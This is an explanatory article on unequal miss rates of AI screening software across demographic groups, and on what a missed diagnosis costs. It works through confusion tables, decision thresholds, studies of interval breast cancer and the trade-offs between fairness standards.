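# Equal False Negative Rates in AI Disease Screening: Missed Diagnoses Across Demographic Groups

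## What a missed case is and what equal miss rates mean

A false negative, or missed case, is a person who has a disease but tests negative for it. A test's miss rate is the share of sick people it misses. Hospitals and screening programmes now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and other images. These systems can have a higher miss rate in one demographic group than in another. Sick people in that group then get their diagnoses later, on average, than equally sick people in other groups. Miss-rate parity requires the miss rate to be the same in every group compared.

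### Screening, and where the AI sits in it

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares it to a sieve. Most people pass through, and the health service offers further investigation to the few who remain. A positive screen is therefore a reason to investigate further, and the diagnosis comes afterwards. *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), from the World Health Organization's European office, contrasts screening with early diagnosis, which starts from people who already have symptoms and so involves far fewer people, roughly one examined for every few thousand screened. Triage, unlike either, sorts patients by urgency. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a patient whom triage software wrongly clears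 gets a lower priority for seeing a clinician.

A false alarm in screening leads to more tests, which usually correct it. When screening misses a case, the patient gets a letter reporting a normal result and is invited back for the next routine screen, which in British breast screening is three years later. Nobody looks for the disease in the meantime. The error is discovered only if symptoms appear before the next screen (for cancer, doctors call this an interval cancer) or if a later screen finds the disease.

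AI can play several roles in this process. It can be the sole reader, as IDx-DR is when it checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI to win US approval in any specialty. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means no physician reviews the images at the point of care. AI can also be a second reader. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that the most common arrangement across 13 studies was for software to replace one radiologist while a human settled disagreements. Or AI can be a filter that clears the lowest-scoring images before any radiologist opens them. In the studies of that design, the software cleared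 between 20% and 70% of examinations. In a weaker role, the software only marks suspicious areas on the image and the radiologist decides.

The software's place in the screening pathway determines what happens to its mistakes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) assessed 17 ways of using one commercial product in one Scottish screening service. In the version that ran live, the AI could only flag mammograms for another look after human readers had cleared them, and this found 11 more cancers. Software used this way cannot cause a miss that the humans would have avoided, but it can if it clears images that no human sees, and no later reader will catch the mistake. So anyone who quotes a miss rate has to say whether it belongs to the software alone or to the whole pathway, including the human readers.

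### Ten thousand people, a hundred of them sick

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The figures in this example are invented, but the proportion of people with the disease is realistic, because routine screening in the Scottish study found 106 cancers among 10,889 women.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 575 |
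| Test negative | 20 (false negatives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates are divisions within this table.

- **Prevalence** is the share of the screened people who have the disease: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity**, or the true positive rate, is the share of the sick whom the test calls positive: 80 / 100, or 80%.
- **Miss rate**, or the false negative rate (FNR), is the rest of that column: 20 / 100, or 20%. It always equals 1 minus sensitivity.
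- **False positive rate** (FPR) is the share of the healthy whom the test calls positive: 495 / 9,900, or 5%. Its complement, 95%, is the specificity.
- **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of positive calls that turn out to be disease: 80 / 575, or about 14%.

Most confusion about these numbers comes from the denominator. The miss rate is the number of missed people divided by the number of sick people, which here is 20%. The same 20 missed people are only 0.2% of everyone screened and 0.2% of everyone with a negative result. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of the system's negative results are correct while the system misses one sick person in five.

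Unlike the other error measures, PPV changes with prevalence, because it is calculated from both columns. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as broadly stable properties of a test and PPV as one that changes with the population. In a worked example from *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, the miss rate is also 20% and the false positive rate is 12.5%, worse than in the table above. Yet the PPV is 61.5%, because about a fifth of the people are sick.

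A miss rate also applies only to a stated disease at a stated severity. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested an algorithm on 1,051 patients with diabetes. The algorithm missed about 40% of the 185 patients who had any retinopathy, but none of the 25 whose retinopathy was bad enough to need referral. Both figures describe the same software on the same photographs, so an auditor who saw only one would judge the software very differently from an auditor who saw only the other.

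### From a score to a yes or no

Image-reading AI usually produces a score rather than a direct yes or no. The breast-screening product in the Scottish study scores each woman's mammograms between 0 and 1, and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score is above a cut-off set in advance. This cut-off is called the decision threshold, and every number in the two-by-two table depends on it.

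Lowering the threshold can turn negative calls into positive ones and never the reverse. Misses can therefore only fall or stay put, and false alarms can only rise or stay put. Here is how that might look for the 10,000 people above, again with invented figures:

| Threshold | Missed, of 100 sick | False alarms, of 9,900 healthy | Miss rate | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 99 | 40% | 1% | 38% |
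| 0.5 | 20 | 495 | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,485 | 10% | 15% | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds ten more sick people but also calls back 990 more healthy people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what the follow-up tests involve, so it can't be decided by statistics alone. In a real example from de Vries and colleagues, the AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that the human readers had passed, at the threshold used live. A stricter threshold would have cut the extra reviews to 896 but missed one of the 11 additional cancers.

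To describe a system without committing to a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* states that the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 100 sick and 9,900 healthy people, there are 990,000 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share of them that the software ranks correctly, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking.

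AUROC is a fair summary of how well a model ranks patients, but a miss rate can't be calculated from it. Two groups can have nearly the same AUROC but quite different error rates at a shared threshold if one group's scores run lower. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found this pattern between race groups in chest X-ray models, with hardly any difference in ranking within a hospital but clear differences in error rates at the shared threshold.

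*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended four items as essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot (which compares predicted risks with actual frequencies), a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. None of the four is a miss rate at the threshold a clinic uses, so an evaluation can follow this advice fully and still omit the number needed to audit missed cases.

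### Miss-rate parity, stated exactly

For two groups a and b, miss-rate parity requires that

P(negative call | disease, group a) = P(negative call | disease, group b)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar reads "given". In words: among people who have the disease, the chance of a negative call does not depend on group. With more than two groups, the equality has to hold between every pair. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measure departures from it by subtracting one side from the other, so that zero means parity.

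Computer scientists call the same condition equal opportunity, a term from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), and usually write it as equal true positive rates, or equal sensitivity. The two versions are equivalent because the miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity, but a gap between groups can look larger when stated as miss rates. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a disease detector with a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 60% in another. The miss rates are 10% and 40%, so a sick person in the second group is four times as likely to go undiagnosed. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports false negative rates because they measure the harm directly.

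The condition of equal miss rates concerns only sick people, so two groups can satisfy it while one gets far more false alarms. It also sets no limit on the miss rate itself, so a system that misses half the sick people in every group satisfies it. It does not require equal numbers of positive calls, which would make little sense for a disease that is more common in one group than in the other.

Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is no substitute. Take the 10,000 people again, at the 0.5 threshold, and divide them into a larger group A and a smaller group B with the same prevalence:

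| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Sick | 80 | 20 |
| Missed | 12 | 8 |
| False alarms | 400 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 94.85% | 94.85% |
| False positive rate | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| **Miss rate** | **15%** | **40%** |

The accuracies agree to the last digit. If group B had group A's error rates, the system would miss 3 of its sick members instead of 8 and would raise 100 false alarms instead of 95. Five extra missed diagnoses and five fewer false alarms cancel out exactly, because accuracy counts every error the same. And since healthy people outnumber the sick 99 to 1, a quarter of a percentage point on the false positive rate is enough to offset 25 points on the miss rate. (A test that called all 10,000 people healthy would score 99%, comfortably better than this one.)

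The same thing happens in less tidy data. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets and applied a common fairness technique that gives some training examples more weight than others. Where the smaller group had the higher prevalence, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Which groups, and how anyone knows who is in them

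Audits usually compare people by race and ethnicity, sex, age and some marker of poverty. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used all of these for chest X-rays. Their marker of poverty was type of health insurance, because patients on Medicaid, a US public insurance programme, often have low incomes. They call it an imperfect proxy. Where insurance is a poor guide to income, an index of neighbourhood deprivation can be used instead. They also looked at combinations, such as Hispanic women, because an average over all women can hide a worse rate in some of them. For skin images, skin type is often a more relevant division, generally measured on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (always burns in the sun) to VI (deeply pigmented). *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) is one audit that compares both age groups and Fitzpatrick types.

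The available data often limit which groups can be compared. Of the three large public X-ray collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied, two gave only the patients' age and sex, so nobody could have checked those two for a racial gap without getting more data from the hospitals.

The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) defines race as a sociopolitical construct for sorting people into a hierarchy, and rejects it as a biological concept. It uses "ethnicity" to refer to shared national, cultural and historical experience, and "ancestry" to refer to a person's line of descent. A gap in miss rates between racial groups therefore shows that a system serves people differently depending on how society has classified them, but it is not by itself evidence of a difference in their bodies. Race is also a poor substitute for skin type when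 skin type affects the image.

Hospitals also record race badly. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, describe clerks filling in race from a patient's surname or appearance, and a New York City health system that had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked parents in three health systems for their child's race and found that the recorded race exactly matched their answer in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the system.

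Health records can misstate a patient's race or ethnicity. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records correctly identified 70.9% of patients who described themselves as Black and 83.8% of those who described themselves as Hispanic. The other 29% and 16% were recorded under another label or none. If such errors are random, they mix members of each group into the other and bring the two measured miss rates closer together, so an audit that relies on the recorded categories will tend to understate the real gap.

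## What a missed diagnosis costs, and for whom

A miss rate counts every missed case equally, but some misses harm patients far more than others. The harm builds up in stages. A normal result reassures the patient, and the disease progresses until symptoms or the next screen reveal it. Treatment starts later and is often harsher, and the patient is more likely to die. Researchers have measured some of these stages much better than others.

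### Reassurance after a normal result

Someone who has just had an all-clear may take a new symptom less seriously. Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, reviewed 19 studies of patients whose symptoms had turned out, or seemed to turn out, to be harmless. In one study of 242 people with colorectal cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those whose doctors had first diagnosed something else and 2.4 months for the rest. Part of that difference arises because a wrong first diagnosis takes up time whatever the patient does next. More direct evidence comes from a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms. Their most common reason for not taking a breast lump to a doctor, given by 15.7%, was that they had already seen a doctor about it. Other patients stayed away because a doctor had dismissed their symptoms the first time and they were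 afraid of looking like hypochondriacs.

Renzi and colleagues left out screening because people without symptoms may react differently. Focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* thought a negative result might lead people (mostly others, not themselves) to put off seeing a doctor for a while, but not if symptoms persisted. False reassurance therefore probably adds some delay for some people, but these studies don't provide enough evidence to quantify it.

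### What a delay does to survival

There is far more evidence on delays in treatment than on the delays in diagnosis that a missed screen causes. In *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay*, Hanna, King and colleagues (2020) pooled 34 studies covering 1,272,681 patients and seven types of cancer. Each extra four weeks before surgery was associated with a 6% to 8% higher risk of death, depending on the cancer. For breast surgery, the hazard ratio (the death rate among patients who waited divided by the rate among those who did not) was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.03 to 1.13.

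The effect compounds in Hanna and colleagues' model, so an eight-week delay raises the risk of death by 17% and a twelve-week delay by 26%. If 12% of breast cancer patients die even without a delay, as they assume, a twelve-week delay means about 3 more deaths per 100 women. Results for drug treatment varied more, with hazard ratios from 1.01 to 1.28, and the one good study of radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery found no effect. A tumour that progresses during the wait can also require more extensive treatment, with more complications, and patients may lose functions such as continence or swallowing.

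All 34 studies were observational, since assigning cancer patients to wait would be unethical. Patients who wait longer may be frailer to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect of waiting. But patients are recorded as having waited a long time only if they survive the wait, and those who do may have less aggressive tumours, which would hide some of the effect.

Newer meta-analyses find different effects of delay for different cancers. In *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* (2025), a four-week delay had a hazard ratio of 1.12 for death from any cause and 1.20 for death from breast cancer. One would expect the larger effect on breast cancer deaths if delay kills by letting the tumour grow. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* (2025) found the opposite pattern, with hazard ratios of 1.14 for death from any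 cause and 1.07 for cancer deaths, and the second figure is compatible with no effect. Frailty may therefore explain some of the colorectal result. For lung cancer, *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* (2025) found hazard ratios of 1.00 to 1.01 for delays of four to twelve weeks. This doesn't prove that waiting is safe, because lung patients with the worst disease are often treated fastest, through emergency or urgent referral, and their deaths raise the death rate among patients with short waits.

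An auditor can't apply any of these figures directly to a missed screen. The review by Hanna and colleagues measures delay from diagnosis, which a missed patient hasn't received. It also covers delays of only roughly four to 16 weeks, and Hanna and colleagues warn against extrapolating further. British breast screens are about 156 weeks apart. Compounding 8% over 39 four-week periods gives a twentyfold hazard, which would raise a 12% death rate to above 90%. Women whose cancers appear after a normal mammogram don't die at anything near that rate.

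### What interval cancers show

Those women provide the closest thing to direct evidence. Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues (2020) studied 69,025 women aged 50 to 64 in Manitoba, Canada, in *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers*. They defined an interval cancer as one that appeared within two years of a normal mammogram.

| | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers |
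|---|---|---|
| Number | 705 | 206 |
| Stage I (small, little or no spread) | 63% | 25% |
| Stage III or IV (advanced) | 7% | 30% |
| Grade 3 (most aggressive-looking cells) | 25% | 49% |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 20 | 29 |

The hazard ratio for death from breast cancer was 5.44 before correction and 3.55 after correction for lead time. Lead time is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would have. It lengthens a woman's survival after diagnosis even if she dies on the same day she would have died anyway. Niraula and colleagues did not correct for length bias, which is probably just as important here. Slow-growing tumours are detectable for years before they cause symptoms, so screening finds many of them, while fast-growing tumours tend to appear between screens. Interval cancers would therefore be deadlier on average even if readers missed nothing.

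Other comparisons give smaller differences, or none. In *Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials*, women whose cancer appeared within a year of a negative mammogram had a hazard ratio of 1.69 for death from breast cancer. Adjusting for both tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes lowered this to 1.34, which is compatible with no difference. But a delay would itself produce a larger tumour with more spread, so the adjustment may also remove the harm that an auditor wants to measure. The same problem affects *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of European studies. Five-year survival was 91% to 94% for screen-detected cancers and 77% to 84% for interval cancers and cancers in unscreened women, and in some studies adjusting for tumour characteristics removed the difference. Song,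 Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Factors and Mortality Among Women With Interval Breast Cancer*, followed 18,194 Korean women and found similar overall mortality in the two groups.

According to *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (2017), Norwegian women with interval cancers survived about as well as women with breast cancer whom the screening programme had not yet invited (hazard ratio 0.98). On that evidence, a woman with an interval cancer loses the benefit of screening but fares about as well as she would have without a screening programme.

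Most interval cancers are not clear reading errors. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) used a review in which panels of five radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of Norwegian patients. Of 788 interval cancers, 39% were not visible on the earlier images, 32% had left minimal signs, and 28% were plainly visible. The plainly visible cancers were less often grade 3 than the invisible ones (36% against 47%), but the women who had them did not do better. Their hazard ratio for death was 1.31 after adjustment for grade and other tumour features. The delay in diagnosis may have cancelled out the advantage of a milder tumour, but with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 2.23, the result could easily be due to chance.

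None of these studies compares a missed cancer with the same cancer found on time, so they can't settle how much harm a miss does. It seems safe to say that missing a breast cancer does harm on average, and that 3.55 overstates that harm.

### Why the same miss can cost one group more

Suppose software misses 20% of cancers in each of two groups. One group can still suffer more harm, for example because its tumours grow faster. A hypothetical tumour that doubles in volume every year will be twice its original volume a year after it is missed, while one that doubles every four months will be eight times its original volume. If a screening programme invites everyone at the same interval, the faster-growing tumour does more damage before the next appointment.

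Triple-negative cancers make up a larger share of breast cancers in some groups than in others. There are fewer ways to treat them because they lack the three markers that hormone treatments and some other targeted drugs act on. *Social disparities in the frequency and severity of triple-negative breast cancer* cites figures from north-east London for 2005 to 2007, when these cancers made up 8% of breast cancers in White women, 19% in South Asian women and 25% in Black women. In Manitoba, tumours without the oestrogen receptor, one of the three markers, had nearly three times the odds of being found between screens rather than at a screen.

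In the United States, Black women get breast cancer somewhat less often than white women but die of it more often. Malhotra (2026), in *Black Women and Breast Cancer*, reports that the death rate of Black women with breast cancer is 37% higher than that of white women. Gray (2026), in *Black women more likely to get breast cancer young*, reports that Black women also tend to get aggressive breast cancers nearly a decade earlier than other women. Gray's article covers a study of blood samples that found signs of faster ageing in Black patients' immune cells, but Sandra McAllister, one of the researchers, told Gray that they do not know what causes these signs or whether they contribute to earlier cancer. The 37% difference reflects everything that affects survival, including treatment, so it cannot be used to calculate the harm from a single missed diagnosis.

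Britain has a similar pattern. Black and Asian women in the UK have a lower incidence of breast cancer than white women but later diagnoses and poorer survival, according to Martins, Lavu and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing ethnic inequalities in diagnostic intervals of breast cancer*. Breast Cancer Now's *uncovering and addressing ethnic inequities in breast cancer diagnosis*, which uses health service data from 2019/20 to 2022/23, found that Black and South Asian women were more likely to have cancer that had already spread to other parts of the body at diagnosis.

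Patients whose disease is missed also need a second chance at diagnosis, and some groups have worse access to one. *Inequalities in routes to diagnosis for individuals diagnosed with breast cancer* (Perchyk, Lemanska and colleagues, 2026) covers 86,564 adults in England diagnosed between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 33.9% were diagnosed through screening, 49.5% through urgent referral for suspected cancer, and 2.9% through an emergency, such as a visit to a hospital's emergency department. Screening found a smaller share of the cancers among Black and Asian patients, people in deprived areas and people with severe mental illness.

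The full paper came out in *Breast Cancer Research* in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Ethnic Gaps in Breast Cancer Screening Diagnoses in England* gives its figures by ethnicity. Compared with White patients, the adjusted odds ratios for diagnosis through screening were 0.87 for Asian patients, 0.71 for Black patients and 0.67 for patients of mixed ethnicity. If screening finds 34 of every 100 cancers in one group, it finds about 27 of every 100 in a group with 0.71 times the odds. Black patients also had 39% higher odds of an emergency diagnosis. The University of Surrey's *Breast cancer care gaps for Black patients* reports that Black patients also waited longer for diagnosis and treatment.

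This study does not measure missed cancers. Everyone in it had a diagnosis, and a low share of diagnoses from screening could mean that fewer women attended, more got cancer outside the screening ages, their tumours grew quickly between screens, or readers missed more cancers. The study did not establish which. It is still relevant to the harm of a missed diagnosis, because a woman whose cancer the software misses has to notice a symptom and get a prompt referral. If that route is slower for her group, the same error delays her diagnosis longer. Income may also affect the delay. WebWire's *Are young women receiving delayed care for breast cancer?* (2026) describes an analysis of adolescents and young adults with breast cancer, most of whom are too young for routine screening. Lower income was associated with delays in care, and delayed diagnosis was associated with later stage.

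### Expected loss per person screened

These differences fit into a short formula:

expected loss per person screened = prevalence × miss rate × average loss per miss

The loss per miss is the difference between what happens to a missed patient and what would have happened if the test had been positive. The unit can be anything that suits the disease, such as years of life. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a miss costs group B half as much again as group A:

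| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 screened | 8 | 6 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Missed cases per 1,000 screened | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average loss per miss | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Expected loss per 1,000 screened** | **1.6** | **1.8** |

Group B loses more even though the miss rates are equal and it has fewer missed cases. The system would have to miss only 17.8% of group B's cases to bring the group's loss down to 1.6.

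The size of the inequality depends on whether the loss is averaged over everyone screened or only over those who are sick. Per person screened, which measures the burden on the whole group, group B loses 12.5% more than group A. Per sick person, which measures what a patient faces once she has the disease, group B loses 50% more (0.3 against 0.2). The gap is smaller per person screened because group B's lower prevalence partly offsets the greater harm from each miss.

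The loss per miss is hard to estimate in practice. None of the studies above estimates it separately for each group, and the 1.5 in the table is made up. An auditor can instead calculate how much larger the loss per miss must be in group B for the two groups' expected losses to be equal. With these prevalences and equal miss rates, it must be one third larger than in group A (8 / 6 = 1.33). Judging whether the true ratio is above or below 1.33 is often easier than estimating it. The formula also leaves out the harm from false alarms.

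### Misses that cost little or nothing

Some patients lose nothing, or even benefit, when a test misses their disease. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the patient's lifetime. A patient whose test misses such a disease avoids treatment she did not need, but she still counts as a full miss in the miss rate.

Overdiagnosis changes the comparison between groups if it is more common in one of them. Suppose a quarter of group A's cases in the table would never have caused trouble, and missing one of them causes no loss, while every other miss still causes a loss of 1. Group A's average loss per miss falls to 0.75 and its expected loss falls to 1.2 per 1,000. The gap in expected loss between the groups triples from 0.2 to 0.6, even though the software has not changed.

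The overall benefit of screening also limits how much harm the average missed diagnosis can do. Niraula and colleagues cite evidence that mammography every two to three years cuts deaths from breast cancer by 10% to 25%, with no demonstrated reduction in deaths from all causes. If screening prevents at most a quarter of breast cancer deaths, then most women whose cancer it finds would have survived or died of the disease whether or not they were screened. Some misses are fatal, but the average harm from a miss is much less than the loss of a life.

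Slow-growing disease also leaves time for a second attempt at diagnosis. Tsuruda and colleagues studied 1,022 cancers found by Norwegian screening, of which 22% had been plainly visible on the previous mammogram but missed. Of the missed cancers, 14% were grade 3, compared with 30% of those that had not shown on the earlier mammogram, and the study found no clear difference in survival. Prostate cancer is often slower still. Hanna and colleagues left it out of their review because delays of the length they were studying probably don't raise mortality. In the study of diabetic retinopathy triage, none of the patients the software missed needed referral, so most of them had time for another examination before they needed treatment.

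Finding some diseases earlier does not change the outcome. For these diseases, a gap in miss rates between groups does not harm health by delaying diagnosis, but there is also little reason to screen for them.

### Harm from a deployed system and harm inferred from error rates

The studies of delay and interval cancers describe human readers and hospital waiting times. Most arguments that biased AI harms patients combine such evidence with error rates measured on stored images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, for instance, trained and tested their models on 707,626 archived chest X-rays. None of the models affected a patient's treatment, and the researchers describe the harm as a risk if hospitals deploy such systems.

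An error rate measured in a study indicates harm only if a hospital uses the software on similar patients at a similar threshold, no later reader catches the mistake, and the delay is long enough to change the outcome. The assumption about later readers holds for software that clears images on its own, but not for the flag-only arrangement in the Scottish study.

To trace harm to a deployed system, investigators would need a patient with a late diagnosis, the score the software gave the earlier image, and a record of whether anyone else looked at that image. They would then need radiologists to judge whether the disease was visible on it, as the Norwegian panels did. Neither Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues nor the Norwegian researchers followed anyone from a deployed system's wrong negative to a late diagnosis. A missed patient looks the same as a healthy one until the disease appears, so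 a hospital with no reported cases may not have checked for them.

Tracing one missed cancer to the software would show that it failed that patient, but investigators would have to review both detected and missed cancers in every group to show that it fails one group more often.

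## When equal miss rates are the right standard

A gap in miss rates counts against a system only if the rates ought to be equal. The claim that they should be equal needs an argument, because researchers have proposed several other standards of fairness, and a system that meets one often fails another.

### The argument for miss-rate parity

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the standard with lending in mind. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, they argue that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. Those who would repay have a claim to the loan, and sick people have a similar claim to a follow-up examination because they need it. The same reasoning therefore calls for equal miss rates in screening.

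A perfect test always has equal miss rates, because it misses no one. Where prevalence differs between groups, it cannot meet the rule that the same proportion of each group should test positive. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reports that many legal and professional frameworks use that rule anyway, because an auditor can check it without knowing who was really sick.

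Hardt, Price and Srebro also argue from incentives. If software reads one group's images badly and miss rates are allowed to differ, sick members of that group are diagnosed late. Requiring equal miss rates forces the screening programme to call back more healthy people in that group to find the same share of the sick, which gives it a reason to pay for better software. The argument is weaker in screening than in lending because a lender that misjudges borrowers loses its own money, whereas the burden of extra false alarms falls partly on healthy members of the group the standard is supposed to protect.

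Equal miss rates are a suitable standard for screening because a miss ends the search for the disease, while further tests usually correct a false alarm. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that even a wrong diagnosis may do less harm than a wrong all-clear, since the patient stays in care and a clinician can still notice the mistake. By contrast, when a court uses risk scores to decide whom to detain, a positive result leads to a penalty, so the false positive rate is the natural one to compare.

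The fit is weaker in three situations:

- **The follow-up is dangerous.** In the earlier threshold example, finding ten more sick people meant calling back 990 more healthy ones. That may be a fair price if the next step is another X-ray. If it is a needle biopsy of the lung, and one biopsy in 100 causes serious injury (an invented figure), the extra false alarms injure about ten healthy people.
- **Follow-up appointments are scarce.** Suppose a clinic's last 100 appointments would find four cancers in group A or two in group B. Moving them to group B may narrow the gap in miss rates, but it leaves two more people undiagnosed overall.
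- **Much of the disease is harmless.** Where overdiagnosis is common, a low miss rate is partly a record of treatment that nobody needed. An auditor can reduce this problem by counting only disease above a stated severity.

### The rival standards

Each standard answers a question that a different patient might ask.

| Standard | What must be equal across groups | The patient's question |
|---|---|---|
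| Miss-rate parity | Miss rate | I am sick. How likely is the test to miss it? |
| Equal false positive rate | False positive rate | I am healthy. How likely is a false alarm? |
| Equalized odds | Miss rate and false positive rate | Does my group affect my chance of a wrong result, whether I am sick or healthy? |
| Equal PPV | Share of positive calls that are disease | I have a positive result. How likely is it that I am sick? |
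| Equal false omission rate | Share of negative calls that are disease | I have an all-clear. How likely is it that I am sick anyway? |
| Calibration | Share of people with disease at each score | Does my score mean the same as it would in another group? |
| Minimum sensitivity | Nothing, but every group must reach a set level | Does the test find enough of the disease in people like me? |

Grazioso and colleagues consider both error rates and predictive values relevant in clinical use, and treat the choice between them as a value judgement that depends on the problem.

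The false omission rate, the share of all-clears that are wrong, depends heavily on prevalence. In the chest X-ray models that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested, it tended to be lower for women and younger patients, whereas the miss rate in most of their data was lower for men and older patients. A much smaller share of the youngest patients were sick, so an all-clear for one of them was likely to be right even though the models missed a larger share of those who were sick. An auditor who looked only at the false omission rate would have concluded that the models served young patients well.

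Equalized odds is stricter than miss-rate parity, and the extra strictness can worsen results. Hardt, Price and Srebro point out that it limits every group to the accuracy the software achieves in the group where it performs worst. Under miss-rate parity, the programme can keep the lower false positive rate it achieves in other groups. In their case study of 301,536 American credit scores, a lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds. These figures come from lending, but the reason for the difference applies to any score.

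Calibration makes scores comparable, which clinicians need to interpret them, but it guarantees very little by itself. Suppose 0.5% of group B has the disease and the software gives every member a score of 0.005. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but at any threshold above 0.005, the software misses every case in the group.

### Why a system cannot meet them all

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation linking the false positive rate, the miss rate, PPV and prevalence. It follows from the two-by-two table in a few steps, with p as the prevalence and N as the number of people a programme screens.

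- The number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR).
- The number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR.
- The ratio (1 − PPV) / PPV is the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives.

Putting the first two lines into the third gives

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

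Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate. The last two factors are then equal, so if prevalence differs, the false positive rates must differ. In general, when prevalence differs, a system can equalize at most two of the three measures. The exceptions are a test with no false positives and a test that finds none of the sick.

In an example of this conflict, the disease affects 1% of group A and 0.5% of group B, and the software has a miss rate of 15% and a false positive rate of 5% in both. Group A has 10,000 members and group B has 20,000, so each has 100 sick members.

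| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Sick | 100 | 100 |
| True positives | 85 | 85 |
| Missed | 15 | 15 |
| False positives | 495 | 995 |
| **PPV** | **14.7%** | **7.9%** |
| False omission rate | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The software finds the same number of sick people in each group, but it screens about twice as many healthy people in group B to do so. Group A needs about 7 follow-up examinations for each case found, and group B needs about 13. A negative result is also more reliable in group B. Neither difference comes from the software treating the groups differently.

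Raising group B's PPV to 14.7% requires a lower false positive rate, because at 5% the sensitivity would have to be an impossible 171%. Lowering the false positive rate to 2.5% with no change in the miss rate would make the two PPVs match, but the software would have to become better at telling sick from healthy people in group B. Otherwise, the programme has to use a stricter threshold for that group, which misses more people. For example, the PPVs would match with a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 32%. Group B would then have 32 missed cases instead of 15, and about 600 fewer false alarms. When follow-up is cheap and safe, the extra missed cases do more harm than the avoided false alarms would, so the programme should keep miss rates equal and let PPV differ.

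The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The software's maker replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct in both groups. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With reoffending rates that far apart, equal predictive values guaranteed unequal error rates.

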